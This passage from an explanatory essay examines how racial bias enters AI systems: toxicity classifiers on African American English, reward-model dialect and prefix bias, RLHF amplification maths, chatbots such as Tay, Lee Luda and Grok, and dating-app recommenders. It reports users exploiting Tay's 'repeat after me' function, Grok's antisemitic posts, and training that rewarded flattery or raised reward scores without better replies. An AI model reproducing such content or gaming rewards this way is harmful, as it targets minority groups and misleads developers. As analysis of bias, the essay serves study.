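| First collection | AAE | 46.3% | 1.1% | 94.3% |
| First collection | White-aligned English | 9.0% | 7.9% | 87.5% |
| Second collection | AAE | 26.0% | 4.2% | 81.4% |
| Second collection | White-aligned English | 4.5% | 30.5% | 82.7% |

The raters had not called the wrongly flagged tweets offensive or abusive. The classifiers went further than the raters by applying a pattern that held across many AAE tweets to individual tweets that didn't fit it. The first classifier was still more accurate on AAE, probably because raters had called most of the AAE tweets offensive. A program that flagged nearly all of them would therefore usually agree with the labels. A developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for AAE speakers.

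The researchers also ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the first collection labelled tweets by Black authors offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by white authors. This difference counts as bias only if Black authors' tweets are no more offensive on average, which the researchers assume but do not show.

They found similar correlations in Perspective, a commercial classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and gave the AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", 95%. *Google's Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem* (Vanian, 2019) reports that a Jigsaw executive welcomed the research but did not say where the company's raters came from.

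### What raters know and believe

To find out whether raters would judge differently if they knew more about the author, Sap and colleagues collected new ratings of 1,351 tweets from three groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw which dialect software had detected, and a third saw the author's likely race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for the AAE tweets:

| What raters saw | Could offend anyone | Offends the rater |
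|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The drop from 26.9% to 23.2% is the only one that could easily be due to chance. Maarten Sap told Vanian that the raters who made the original labels "just didn't know the context".

However, besides context, the second and third groups received instructions saying that certain words are "usually less toxic when used by a minority", which comes close to giving them the answer. Some raters may also have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiment shows that a small change to the task can change the labels a good deal, but not how much of the change came from a better understanding of the tweets.

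About three quarters of these crowdworkers were white. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested whether white raters find AAE posts more offensive than Black raters do. In the first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts, five of them in AAE, and white and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, contrary to what the researchers had expected. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives and people who valued tradition found the AAE posts slightly more offensive than others did.

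Attitudes mattered much more for posts that expressed racism against Black people. The higher raters scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found those posts (a correlation of −0.51). The first study had only five AAE posts and about 80 Black raters, so it could have missed a modest racial difference. Still, it suggests that a developer can't remove the bias against AAE just by changing the racial mix of the raters.

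Replacing human raters with language models doesn't remove the bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All 19 rated text in African American English (AAE) lower for professional tone and for how educated the writer seemed, and 18 rated it more toxic, though by a much smaller margin. The lower ratings for professional tone may only reflect a convention that AAE is informal. All 19 models also gave AAE lower ratings for whether the writer should be hired, which is harder to explain that way.

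### From choices to scores

Reward models learn from choices between two answers because people find it easier to compare answers than to give each a consistent mark. To turn the choices into scores, most rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and links the scores of two answers, *r*(A) and *r*(B), to the chance that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

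Here exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

Suppose raters see many pairs of equally good answers, one in standard English and one in African American English (AAE), and choose the standard one 55% of the time. The reward model that best fits these choices gives standard English a small bonus of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, that has nothing to do with the quality of the answer.

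A 55% majority can come from prejudice in only a few raters. If one rater in ten always chose standard English and the other nine had no preference, 55% of all choices would favor it. The reward model is trained only on the pooled choices, so strong dislike among a few raters produces the same bonus for standard English as faint dislike among all of them.

### How training can enlarge a small preference

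If developers trained a language model only to raise its reward score, it could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so they add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the standard objective:

maximise: average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the new model's answers. The number β sets how much the distance counts, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began, even when moving further would increase the reward.

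With only two possible answers, the solution takes a few lines. Let *q* be the share of standard-English answers before training, *p* the share afterwards, and *g* the reward gap. The objective is then

*p* × *g* − β × [*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))]

At the maximum its slope is zero, which gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *q*/(1 − *q*) × exp(*g*/β)

The same holds for any number of answers, with each answer's new probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). In the example, exp(*g*) is 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. Training multiplies the starting odds by 1.22 when β = 1 and by 1.22¹⁰, or about 7.4, when β = 0.1.

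| β | Share of standard English, starting from 50% | Share of standard English, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 98% | more than 99% |

When the starting model uses both dialects equally, β = 1 reproduces the raters' 55% preference. At β = 0.1, the same preference, which most people would hardly notice in themselves, leads the model to use the favored dialect in 88% of its answers. Without any penalty, the model would always give the answer with the higher score. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a 51% to 49% split, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states it as a theorem.

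The right-hand column shows a different problem, which is the main subject of Xiao and colleagues' paper. The penalty keeps the new model close to the starting model, so if the starting model rarely writes AAE, the new one will too, even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the proportions in the output match the preferences. In tests on two language models, this brought the output 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than the standard method did.

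The example assumes that all answers in one dialect are equally good. Real answers vary, and this can reverse the result, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows for a different trait. Suppose every standard-English answer scores 0.2, while 90% of AAE answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are excellent, score 0.6. If the dialects start with equal shares, β = 1 gives standard English 53% of the output. Strengthening the training to β = 0.1 makes the few excellent answers so probable that AAE makes up 85%. Strong training therefore favors the highest-scoring answers, which may not be in the dialect with the higher average score. A dialect penalty matters most when the best answers in both dialects are about equally good.

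All of this concerns the dialect a model writes in. A model can also associate covert stereotypes with people who write in AAE, and feedback training left these stereotypes almost unchanged in Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

### Do reward models penalise AAE?

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models that anyone can download. They started from a standard benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. Removing items that contained code left 1,843. They then translated everything into AAE automatically, using one program that applied ten grammar rules, such as leaving out "is", and another that changed spellings to suggest pronunciation.

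A reward model gets an item right if it gives the better answer the higher score. All 17 models got fewer items right in the African American English (AAE) version. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models. Such errors can affect a chatbot's behaviour, because training compares answers to the same prompt and pushes the chatbot towards whichever scores higher.

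In one item, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model correctly scored a polite refusal above the answer "1234" when the item was in standard English, but scored "1234" higher in the African American English (AAE) version.

This example also points to a weakness in the method. The translated refusal contained the phrase "deh owner of deh device", while the worse answer, "1234", had no words to translate. In another item, the rules introduced spellings such as "dair" and "deatals" into a full explanation of identity theft, which lost to a one-line refusal with only one altered word. The rules are more likely to produce something odd in long, helpful answers than in short, unhelpful ones. Some of the lost accuracy may be a reaction to misspelling rather than to AAE.

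The researchers also compared the two dialects' scores directly, and the result depended on the type of text. Their second source was 2,365 AAE texts, mostly tweets, that people had rewritten in standard English.

| Text | Models favouring standard English | Models favouring AAE | No significant preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated benchmark answers | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-written pairs | 6 | 9 | 2 |

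The preference for standard English was moderate to very large in every model on the machine-translated answers, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. Most of the effects on the human-written pairs were small, and the largest, −0.65, favoured AAE.

Neither set is a fair test. The human-written pairs are mostly tweets, which reward models don't normally score, and they came without prompts, so the researchers had to leave the prompt blank. The machine-translated answers have the right format but are not convincing AAE. Speakers of the dialect had rated the respelling program's texts an average of 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The dialect detector from the toxicity study put the probability of AAE at about 10% for the translated answers, compared with 6% for the originals and 39% for human-written AAE.

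The models therefore penalized text most consistently when it least resembled real AAE. This undermines the general claim that reward models prefer standard English to AAE. The results still support the narrower conclusion that reward models become less reliable when text has some features of AAE along with unusual spellings, and a real user's messages may have both. The benchmark can't measure how much accuracy the models would lose on answers that AAE speakers wrote, because the human-written pairs don't contain a better and a worse answer to choose between.

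Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 models preferred a standard-English reply even when the prompt was in AAE. This result depends on the same translations. It is also unclear whether a chatbot should reply in the user's dialect. The researchers cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less desirable, including less trustworthy, than one that used standard English.

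*The Dialect Tax* includes a newer test, which also found no uniform penalty. The test gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard English and AAE, paired with the same correct answer. Eight of the ten scored the two versions differently. On average, scores were higher for standard English on problems about algorithms and for AAE on logic and planning. All the effects were small, at most 0.25.

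These differences matter less for a chatbot's behaviour than they may seem to, because only the question changed. If a reward model lowers the score of every answer to a question in AAE by the same amount, the deduction cancels out when training compares those answers. A gap in scores does harm only if it changes which answer scores highest.

The same paper reports that when a single word is given as the answer to a question about "the greatest thing ever", reward models score words found only in the AAE texts higher than words found only in the standard ones. The AAE words include "wanna" and "lil", and the standard ones include "calculate" and "regardless", so the words' meanings could explain the result as easily as their dialect.

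### Answers that state a race

Reward models can also react to race when an answer states it outright. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) made copies of an answer that began "I am black.", "I am white." or "I am hispanic.", and left one copy unchanged. They paired the copies and tested which one a reward model preferred. An unbiased model would pick each copy in a pair half the time.

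They trained their own reward models on two kinds of data. The first came from four advice and discussion forums on Reddit, where the "preferred" comment is the one with more upvotes. These votes come from readers reacting to a live discussion, not from paid raters. The second kind came from the AI company Anthropic and consists of human choices between machine-written answers.

One model, trained on Reddit's legal advice forum, showed these preferences:

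| Comparison | How often the first copy won |
|---|---|
| "I am black." against no statement | 99% |
| "I am hispanic." against no statement | 95% |
| "I am white." against no statement | 91% |
| "I am black." against "I am hispanic." | 82% |
| "I am black." against "I am white." | 79% |
| "I am hispanic." against "I am white." | 73% |

Adding "I am black." to the start of a comment could make the model prefer it to advice that Reddit's voters had rated higher. The model normally agreed with the voters on 79% of pairs, but agreement fell by 15 points when the researchers added the sentence to the comment with fewer votes and left the other unchanged.

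Across the Reddit forums and the different base models, answers with "I am black." usually did best, followed by "I am hispanic.", "I am white." and no statement. For Anthropic's data the order was roughly the reverse, though the results were noisier. Answers with no statement and with "I am white." did about equally well, followed by "I am hispanic." and then "I am black." Both patterns are racial bias, because the answers were otherwise identical, but they favour different groups.

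### Where the bias comes from

Kumar and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the preference data. A reward model is built from an ordinary language model, called its base model, and could also have inherited its preferences from there. The researchers had the base models compare the same answers before any preference training, and their preferences differed. Flan-T5-Large strongly favoured "white" over "Hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, the models' preferences became much more alike. The same base models also ended up with different preferences when trained on different data, so the base model can't explain the reversal between Reddit and Anthropic.

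This is good evidence that the data matters, but it doesn't show that the voters or raters preferred one race to another. The two sources differ in who wrote the answers, who judged them and what they were about, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. A Reddit comment that begins with a personal statement may get votes because its author has relevant experience. Someone who mentions being Black may often be describing discrimination firsthand, while people who mention being white may do so for other reasons. A reward model could learn from the votes to score such openings higher, even if no voter cared about the commenter's race. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the finding that every racial statement scored higher than no statement on Reddit.

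The researchers suggest that unnatural text explains part of the Anthropic result. A chatbot's answer doesn't normally begin "I am black.", so a reward model trained on chatbot answers may give any such opening a lower score. That would explain why answers without such an opening scored well. It doesn't explain why "I am white." scored higher than "I am black.", because both are equally odd for a chatbot. Unnatural text is a stronger objection to Mire and colleagues' results, because only one text in each of their comparisons contained the odd spellings.

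In a further experiment, Kumar and colleagues added copies of the training pairs with randomly chosen racial statements but the original preferences. Models trained on this larger set were much less influenced by the statements when choosing the better answer. Data can therefore override the bias, but the experiment doesn't show that data caused it, because enough examples in which race is irrelevant would probably also weaken an inherited association.

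There is also evidence that a base model's influence can last. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. The researchers then trained both on identical preference data. The gap narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and a third family of models, Qwen, remained different even after that many.

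They did not test race, so their result is evidence about how reward models learn rather than about racial bias itself, but it weakens the argument that the data must be responsible. Kumar and colleagues found that preferences converged after training on only about 10,000 pairs from each forum, though less completely for race than for gender. Both results could hold if preference data replaces a base model's associations only where it carries a consistent signal. It probably carries none for AAE, because Mire and colleagues found very little AAE in the public datasets behind the reward models they tested. If so, the scores a reward model gives AAE may depend more on the web text its base model was trained on than on raters' choices.

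Mire and colleagues call for pairs of answers that speakers of African American English have written in the usual format for reward models. Researchers could then train several base models on the same pairs and vary only the raters. Differences between groups of raters would point to the ratings as the source of bias, and differences between base models would point to what those models had learned beforehand. Odd spellings would not confuse the results.

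## Chatbots and platforms that learn from their users

Paid raters influence a system before its release. Afterward, a much larger and less predictable group of people affects it by chatting with it, posting where it operates and choosing among the items it shows them. When a chatbot then produces something racist, news reports usually say that it "learned" this from its users. "Learned" can mean any of four different processes, and a fix for one may not affect another.

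### Four routes from users to output

The table shows what can happen after somebody types a racist joke to a chatbot. The "context" is all the text a model receives to produce a reply, including the developers' instructions, the conversation so far and any posts the software has fetched.

| Route | What happens to the joke | Who feels the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a user's words | The software sends the joke back on request | Whoever sees the reply |
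| Reading posts into the context | The joke is part of the text the model is continuing, so similar jokes become more probable | People in the same conversation or thread |
| Updating the model on conversations | Developers add the conversation to the training data, and training changes the model | All later users |
| Optimising for engagement or choices | Nobody need keep the joke, but the system records that people went on chatting after it, and training favours replies with that effect | All later users |

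One way to check whether the joke has had an effect beyond the conversation is to ask the same question from a new account where nobody has told the joke. If the joke still changes the answer, its effect has been stored, either in the model or in notes that the software keeps about past chats. Outsiders can seldom run this test after an incident, because by then the company has usually changed the system or switched it off.

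### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated how Americans aged 18 to 24 write on social media, on 23 March 2016. People could talk to it on Twitter, GroupMe and Kik. Fortune (2016) reported that day that Microsoft did not specify the technology behind Tay and said only that it had mined public data and used material from a staff that included improvisational comedians.

Users soon got Tay to post racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. A week later, engineers accidentally put it back on Twitter during a test. It posted about smoking cannabis, got stuck sending the same message several times a second, and went offline again. Microsoft released a different chatbot, Zo, that December.

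Microsoft's explanation for Tay's tweets changed within two days. The company first said of Tay that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Snopes, *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay*, 2016). On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, apologised for the tweets (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016). He blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability. The first statement suggests that the model changed as people talked to it, while Lee's explanation would fit a feature that people misused. Microsoft never said publicly what the vulnerability was.

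BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to get an antisemitic remark from Tay and received a reply declining to comment. The user then typed "repeat after me", and Tay posted the user's words as its own. Many of the most notorious tweets came about this way. Such tweets show only that the software could copy text, although BuzzFeed News treats this method as a way of teaching Tay hate speech.

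Some of the tweets need another explanation. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* discusses an exchange in which somebody asked Tay whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay replied "It was made up" with a clapping emoji. The reply could have come from the public data that Microsoft used before launch, from something another user had typed that day, or from a stock phrase that happened to fit the question. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) describes a system designed to reuse text from its conversations in its replies, and objects to calling this "learning". The objection is fair, because a program that stores and reuses sentences can offend a stranger without having formed any general association between a group and a trait.

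Microsoft has never published enough for outsiders to know whether the repeating function was built in or learned, whether the model itself changed during those 16 hours, or how many of the tweets came from each source. The developers had anticipated some trouble over race, and the chatbot gave safe, prepared answers to questions about Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police killed in 2014. Blocking a topic this way doesn't help when a user supplies the offensive sentence and asks the chatbot to repeat it.

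Tay is usually cited as an example of a machine that picked up racism from the public. It is good evidence that a chatbot can publish its users' racism, but weak evidence that Tay acquired stereotypes from them.

### Lee Luda

Lee Luda is a clearer case of learning from people's conversations, though these took place before its release and mostly between other people. The South Korean company Scatter Lab launched the chatbot on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student, and it drew hundreds of thousands of users within weeks.

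Scatter Lab also ran apps that analysed messages between couples and friends, for instance to estimate how much affection they showed. Users uploaded their private chats from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service. According to the country's privacy regulator, Scatter Lab used about 9.4 billion of these messages, from some 600,000 people, to develop Lee Luda. The company then built a database of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, from which the chatbot selected its replies.

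Press reports soon described replies that used a racial slur for Black people, expressed disgust at lesbians, or were hostile to transgender and disabled people. Some users had set out to provoke the chatbot, but it chose its replies from sentences that real people had already typed, so a hostile reply could be something somebody had once written to a friend or partner. Because the software looked for a reply that suited the conversation, a leading question about a minority could bring up a remark that was very rare among the 100 million sentences.

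Scatter Lab apologised and suspended the service in January 2021, about three weeks after launch. The regulator fined it that April for using the messages without proper consent. Unlike with Tay, removing a "repeat after me" function would not have prevented the harm from Lee Luda. Filtering the stored sentences could have removed the slurs, but probably not every reply that was hostile only as an answer to a particular question.

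### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when users of the social network X tag it in a thread. On 8 July 2025 it posted praise for Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Several posts concerned an apparently fictional person surnamed Steinberg. Grok treated the surname as a sign that she was Jewish and therefore hostile to white people, so the surname worked as a proxy, just as a name on a job application does. CBS News reports that Grok posted corrections about Steinberg and then resumed the antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation.

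The company offered three explanations in five days:

- On 8 July, xAI wrote that it was removing the posts, and that X's millions of users helped it to see where it should update the model's training.
- On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", in a post that PolitiFact quotes.
- On 12 July, xAI blamed a software update that had brought back old instructions. These made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

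The last explanation is the most detailed. To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changed. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines they identified. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another required it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The third was an instruction to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging".

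Together, these lines could turn one user's post into Grok's position without any training on users' posts. Suppose a user writes something antisemitic and tags Grok. The software gathers the thread, adds the instructions and passes everything to the model. Because the model has instructions to match the thread's tone, an antisemitic reply becomes more likely. That reply then joins the thread and may be included in the next request. According to xAI, the instructions led Grok to reinforce any leanings users had already shown, including hate speech in the same thread.

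xAI stressed that the fault lay in the instructions and not in the underlying language model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports. This is probably right about what changed that week, but it is only half of an explanation. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, the researcher Solomon Messing points out that a model which met such material in pretraining may go on to mimic it. The instructions never mentioned Jews or Hitler. They brought out associations that the model already had, and removing them would not have removed the associations. A model with different training might have followed the same three lines and been merely rude. Outsiders can't tell how far the model was at fault, because xAI described its ablations without publishing the results.

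### Learning whom people like

Tay and Grok made news because anyone could read what they posted. But a system that learns from users' choices may never produce an offensive word. Dating apps, for example, record whom each person likes and rejects and use that record to decide whom to show next.

Ann, Beth, Carol and Dee use an app that doesn't ask about race. It has shown them some of these four men: Adam and Ben, who are white, and Chris and David, who are Black.

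| | Adam | Ben | Chris | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | like | like | reject | reject |
| Beth | like | like | reject | like |
| Carol | reject | reject | like | like |
| Dee | like | not shown | not shown | not shown |

The app uses collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of people who have chosen similarly. In a simple version, each of the other women gets a weight equal to the share of profiles on which she and Dee agree. So far that means only Adam, so Ann and Beth get a weight of 1 and Carol gets 0. The prediction is then

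chance that Dee likes a man = (total weight of the women who liked him) / (total weight of the women who judged him)

This gives 100% for Ben, 50% for David and 0% for Chris. The app therefore shows Ben, the white man, to Dee first, and may never show her Chris. The ranking is based only on the fact that women who like Adam tend to like Ben and reject Chris. The app has no field for race and has not processed any photographs.

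Dee may have liked Adam because they both climb. If she now likes Ben too, she agrees with Ann and Beth on both profiles and with Carol on neither. The prediction for Chris stays at 0%, and her record seems to confirm it, although she never had the chance to rate him. This also hurts Chris, because the app hides him from a woman who didn't reject him.

Large apps, with millions of users, use more elaborate methods. A common one gives every user and every profile a list of numbers, much like a word embedding, and adjusts the lists until they predict the recorded choices. If many people choose by race, a pattern in those numbers will probably follow race, even if the data has no race labels.

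#### What real daters do

There is good evidence that people's choices on dating sites can show racial preferences they say they don't have. In 2014, Ashton Anderson and colleagues compared the stated preferences of more than 250,000 users of an American dating site with whom they contacted. Users who said they had no preference for their own race still behaved, on average, as though they did. An app that learned from their behaviour would learn that preference too.

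In 2016, users of the dating app Coffee Meets Bagel who had ticked "no preference" for ethnicity complained that it kept showing them people of their own ethnicity. One of its founders replied that many such users had a clear preference, judging by whom they liked. The app asked users for their ethnicity, so this is an example of a system following users' choices over their stated wishes, but not of a system inferring race on its own. Dating companies rarely publish their matching methods, so the claim that an app with no race field would do the same is an inference from how collaborative filtering works and from the choices in the data.

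Whether the result counts as bias depends partly on whose preference it is. Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph (2021), in *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms*, note that people may have good reasons to want a partner of their own race, particularly if they belong to an oppressed group. They also cite evidence that the scarcity of interracial relationships helps to keep incomes and neighbourhoods unequal. A filter that Ann sets herself can be defended as respecting her wishes, but that defence doesn't cover the app's treatment of Dee, because the app applies Ann's preferences to Dee based on one man they both liked.

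#### A simulation of dating without a race filter

Jevan Hutson and colleagues argued in 2018 that a dating platform could change a good deal by altering its design, for instance by dropping the option to search by race. Anderson and colleagues doubted that more opportunity to meet would be enough. Ionescu and colleagues used a computer simulation to test how much a platform could change this way, so their results describe artificial daters rather than real ones.

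Each simulated user was either Black or white and had several other traits. Users searched by whichever trait mattered most to them, sent messages, and started or ended relationships. When a profile left out race, users guessed it from the other traits, based on the combinations of traits they had met before. A good experience with someone of their own race made them care more about finding a partner of that race.

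Without a race filter, 18.3% of long-term relationships were interracial, compared with 10.5% with one, but the total number of long-term relationships was almost a fifth lower. That works out to roughly 40% more interracial couples and about a quarter fewer same-race couples. In absolute numbers, the fall in same-race couples was much larger than the rise in interracial ones, and a company that depends on satisfied customers might not accept that.

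Removing the filter helped less when race correlated strongly with traits that users could still search by. This is the proxy problem again, except that here the simulated people make the inference. The researchers deliberately left out matching algorithms, so the simulation can't show what happens when software makes the same inference for everyone. A system like the one in the four-user example could undo some of the benefit, because it would keep sorting people by past choices after the filter was removed.

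### Training on users' conversations

Companies now routinely train chatbots on their users' conversations, with more safeguards than Tay had. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the artificial characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta made 15 versions of the model and released eight of them after the public launch in July 2024.

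Each round starts with users' conversations with the current version. Software filters them for privacy and safety and picks a varied sample. Paid raters then compare possible replies, and their choices train a reward model that is used to train the next version. Most of the judgments the chatbot learns from therefore come from raters rather than users. In week-long trials on randomly chosen users, seven of the eight released versions increased engagement, which Meta measured by how regularly and how much people used the characters.

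Meta had also hoped to learn directly from users' behaviour, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes, but these signals were misleading. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups came to favour flattery. Meta ended up using such signals only to help choose training examples.

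Even so, the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9% with version 12, although a reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time. Training had raised the reward model's scores without making the replies better for users.

#### Habits that come from the conversation

The result most relevant to bias concerns why Meta's model used too many emojis. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation and that training amplified this pattern. To test whether the reward model was responsible, they removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis in a reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. The researchers now clean the conversations before training on them.

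Another possible explanation is that wording acted as a proxy for emojis. Emojis tend to come with warm, excitable wording, which remained in the reward model's input, so rewarding that wording could also teach the model to use emojis. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to train on the same conversations with the emojis removed from the earlier turns, and they report no such run. In either case, hiding a feature from the reward model does not stop the trained model from learning it.

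Nie and colleagues do not report measuring race. A model could plausibly absorb a user's stereotypes from earlier turns as it does emojis, although emojis are a matter of style and Meta's safety filters look for hateful content. These filters would probably catch slurs more reliably than, for example, a slightly colder tone towards a character with a Black-sounding name.

The closest they come to comparing groups of users is in describing a problem with language. The model often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi, and the reward model made this worse by scoring English replies higher. After Meta collected new comparisons to correct the problem, the failure rate on a set of difficult examples fell from 75% to 1.5%. This shows that a process which raises average engagement can serve one group badly, and that developers can fix the fault once they measure it, but it isn't evidence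 of racial bias.

#### When users' reactions mislead

Meta checks each version before release. A model that trained itself every night on a user's phone would have no such check, and Kongsilp (2026) studied what might happen to one in *Learning through Discernment*. The experiments used small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted, then at night the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", the longest lasting a simulated year.

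Most of the experiments took place in an imitation online shop, where the smaller model initially scored about 13 out of 100. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the score reached about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work after receiving the user's comments, its score rose for several days and then fell. Over a year, such models peaked at 52 and ended at 5. Nearly all of the gains and losses were in one simple skill, finishing a purchase, so the figures may not apply to subtler abilities.

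Kongsilp then tried a separate model that read only the user's side of the exchange, but it could score a failure as a success when the user was polite. One simulated shopper got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left, and the model rated this a complete success. Three of five lives collapsed after learning from such failures on the first night. An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of the five lives that used it stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks, but they produced only about two usable lessons a day and had lost most of their gains by day 60.

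Across 97 two-week lives, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with worse scores (a correlation of −0.81). Kongsilp points out that this correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night's results are more convincing because all the models started out about equally good. In seven of the 20 lives that used a separate reader, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven lives ended with a score of 3 or less.

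The worst results came from a customer-service test in which users couldn't see whether the assistant had done what they asked. They thanked it sincerely and the reader understood them correctly, but 80% of the accepted lessons were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

Kongsilp did not measure race either, and every user was simulated. But the customer-service result suggests a problem that a study of race could test. For example, models in Kearney and colleagues' study suggested lower salaries to non-white users. A person who gets such a suggestion has no way of knowing that somebody else got a higher figure. If the person says thank you, a system that learns from reactions will count the answer as a success and train on it.

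## Bias learned by acting among others

A chatbot trained on its users' reactions still learns from people's words and clicks. A system can also learn from the results of its own actions. It chooses a partner, makes an offer or hires someone, then adjusts its behavior based on what it gained or lost. Such a system can come to sort others by group even though nobody gave it a stereotype. This can happen whenever groups look different and the system knows too little about each individual.

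### Copying how people move

The simplest way to learn how to act among people is to copy them. Engineers who want a robot to move politely through a crowd can record how people walk around one another and train the robot to do the same. In one method, inverse reinforcement learning, software looks for a scoring rule that makes the recorded paths the best choices, and the robot then follows that rule. If the people in the recordings kept further away from Black pedestrians than from white ones, the robot would score better by doing the same, as long as its cameras picked up skin colour or something that goes with it.

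Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, argue that robots trained this way could copy unequal treatment and even amplify it. They accept that a robot may have good reason to move at a different speed around older people than around young ones, but they see no fair reason for a difference by race. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't describe a robot that learned to avoid a racial group. Their most detailed example concerns gender. A navigation model from other researchers gives each pedestrian a personal zone, and under its rules the robot never comes close enough to a woman to interact with her. The model's designers wrote those rules, so the robot didn't learn them by imitation.

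A learner that pursues a reward can start treating groups unequally even with nobody to copy, whereas imitation can only pass on unequal treatment that people already practise.

### A model of choosing partners

The boat-race experiment by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, in which simulated players came to pick partners by colour, rests on a game called the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if both take part, while either can catch a hare alone, and each decides without knowing what the other will do. Going for the stag counts as cooperating and going for the hare as defecting. In the researchers' example, a player receives these payoffs:

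| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | *R* = 3 | *S* = 0 |
| Player defects | *T* = 1 | *P* = 1 |

Defecting earns 1 whatever the partner does. Cooperating earns 3 if the partner also cooperates and nothing otherwise, so it earns more on average when the chance that the partner cooperates is above a third. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains nothing by betraying a partner who cooperates, so the difficulty is finding such a partner.

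The game runs for *k* rounds and players choose whom to play with. They can see everyone's colour at once, but they find out how somebody plays only through experience. The chance that a player's first partner cooperates is ρ (rho). The researchers compare four policies, here with ρ = 0.5:

| Policy | What the player does | Total payoff | *k* = 2 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual unconditional | Picks a partner by colour, cooperates and stays, whatever the partner does | *k*[ρ*R* + (1 − ρ)*S*] | 3 | 12 |
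| Visual reciprocator | Picks by colour, leaves a partner who defects and tries another of the same colour | *kR* − [(1 − ρ)/ρ][1 − (1 − ρ)^*k*](*R* − *S*) | 3.75 | 21.0 |
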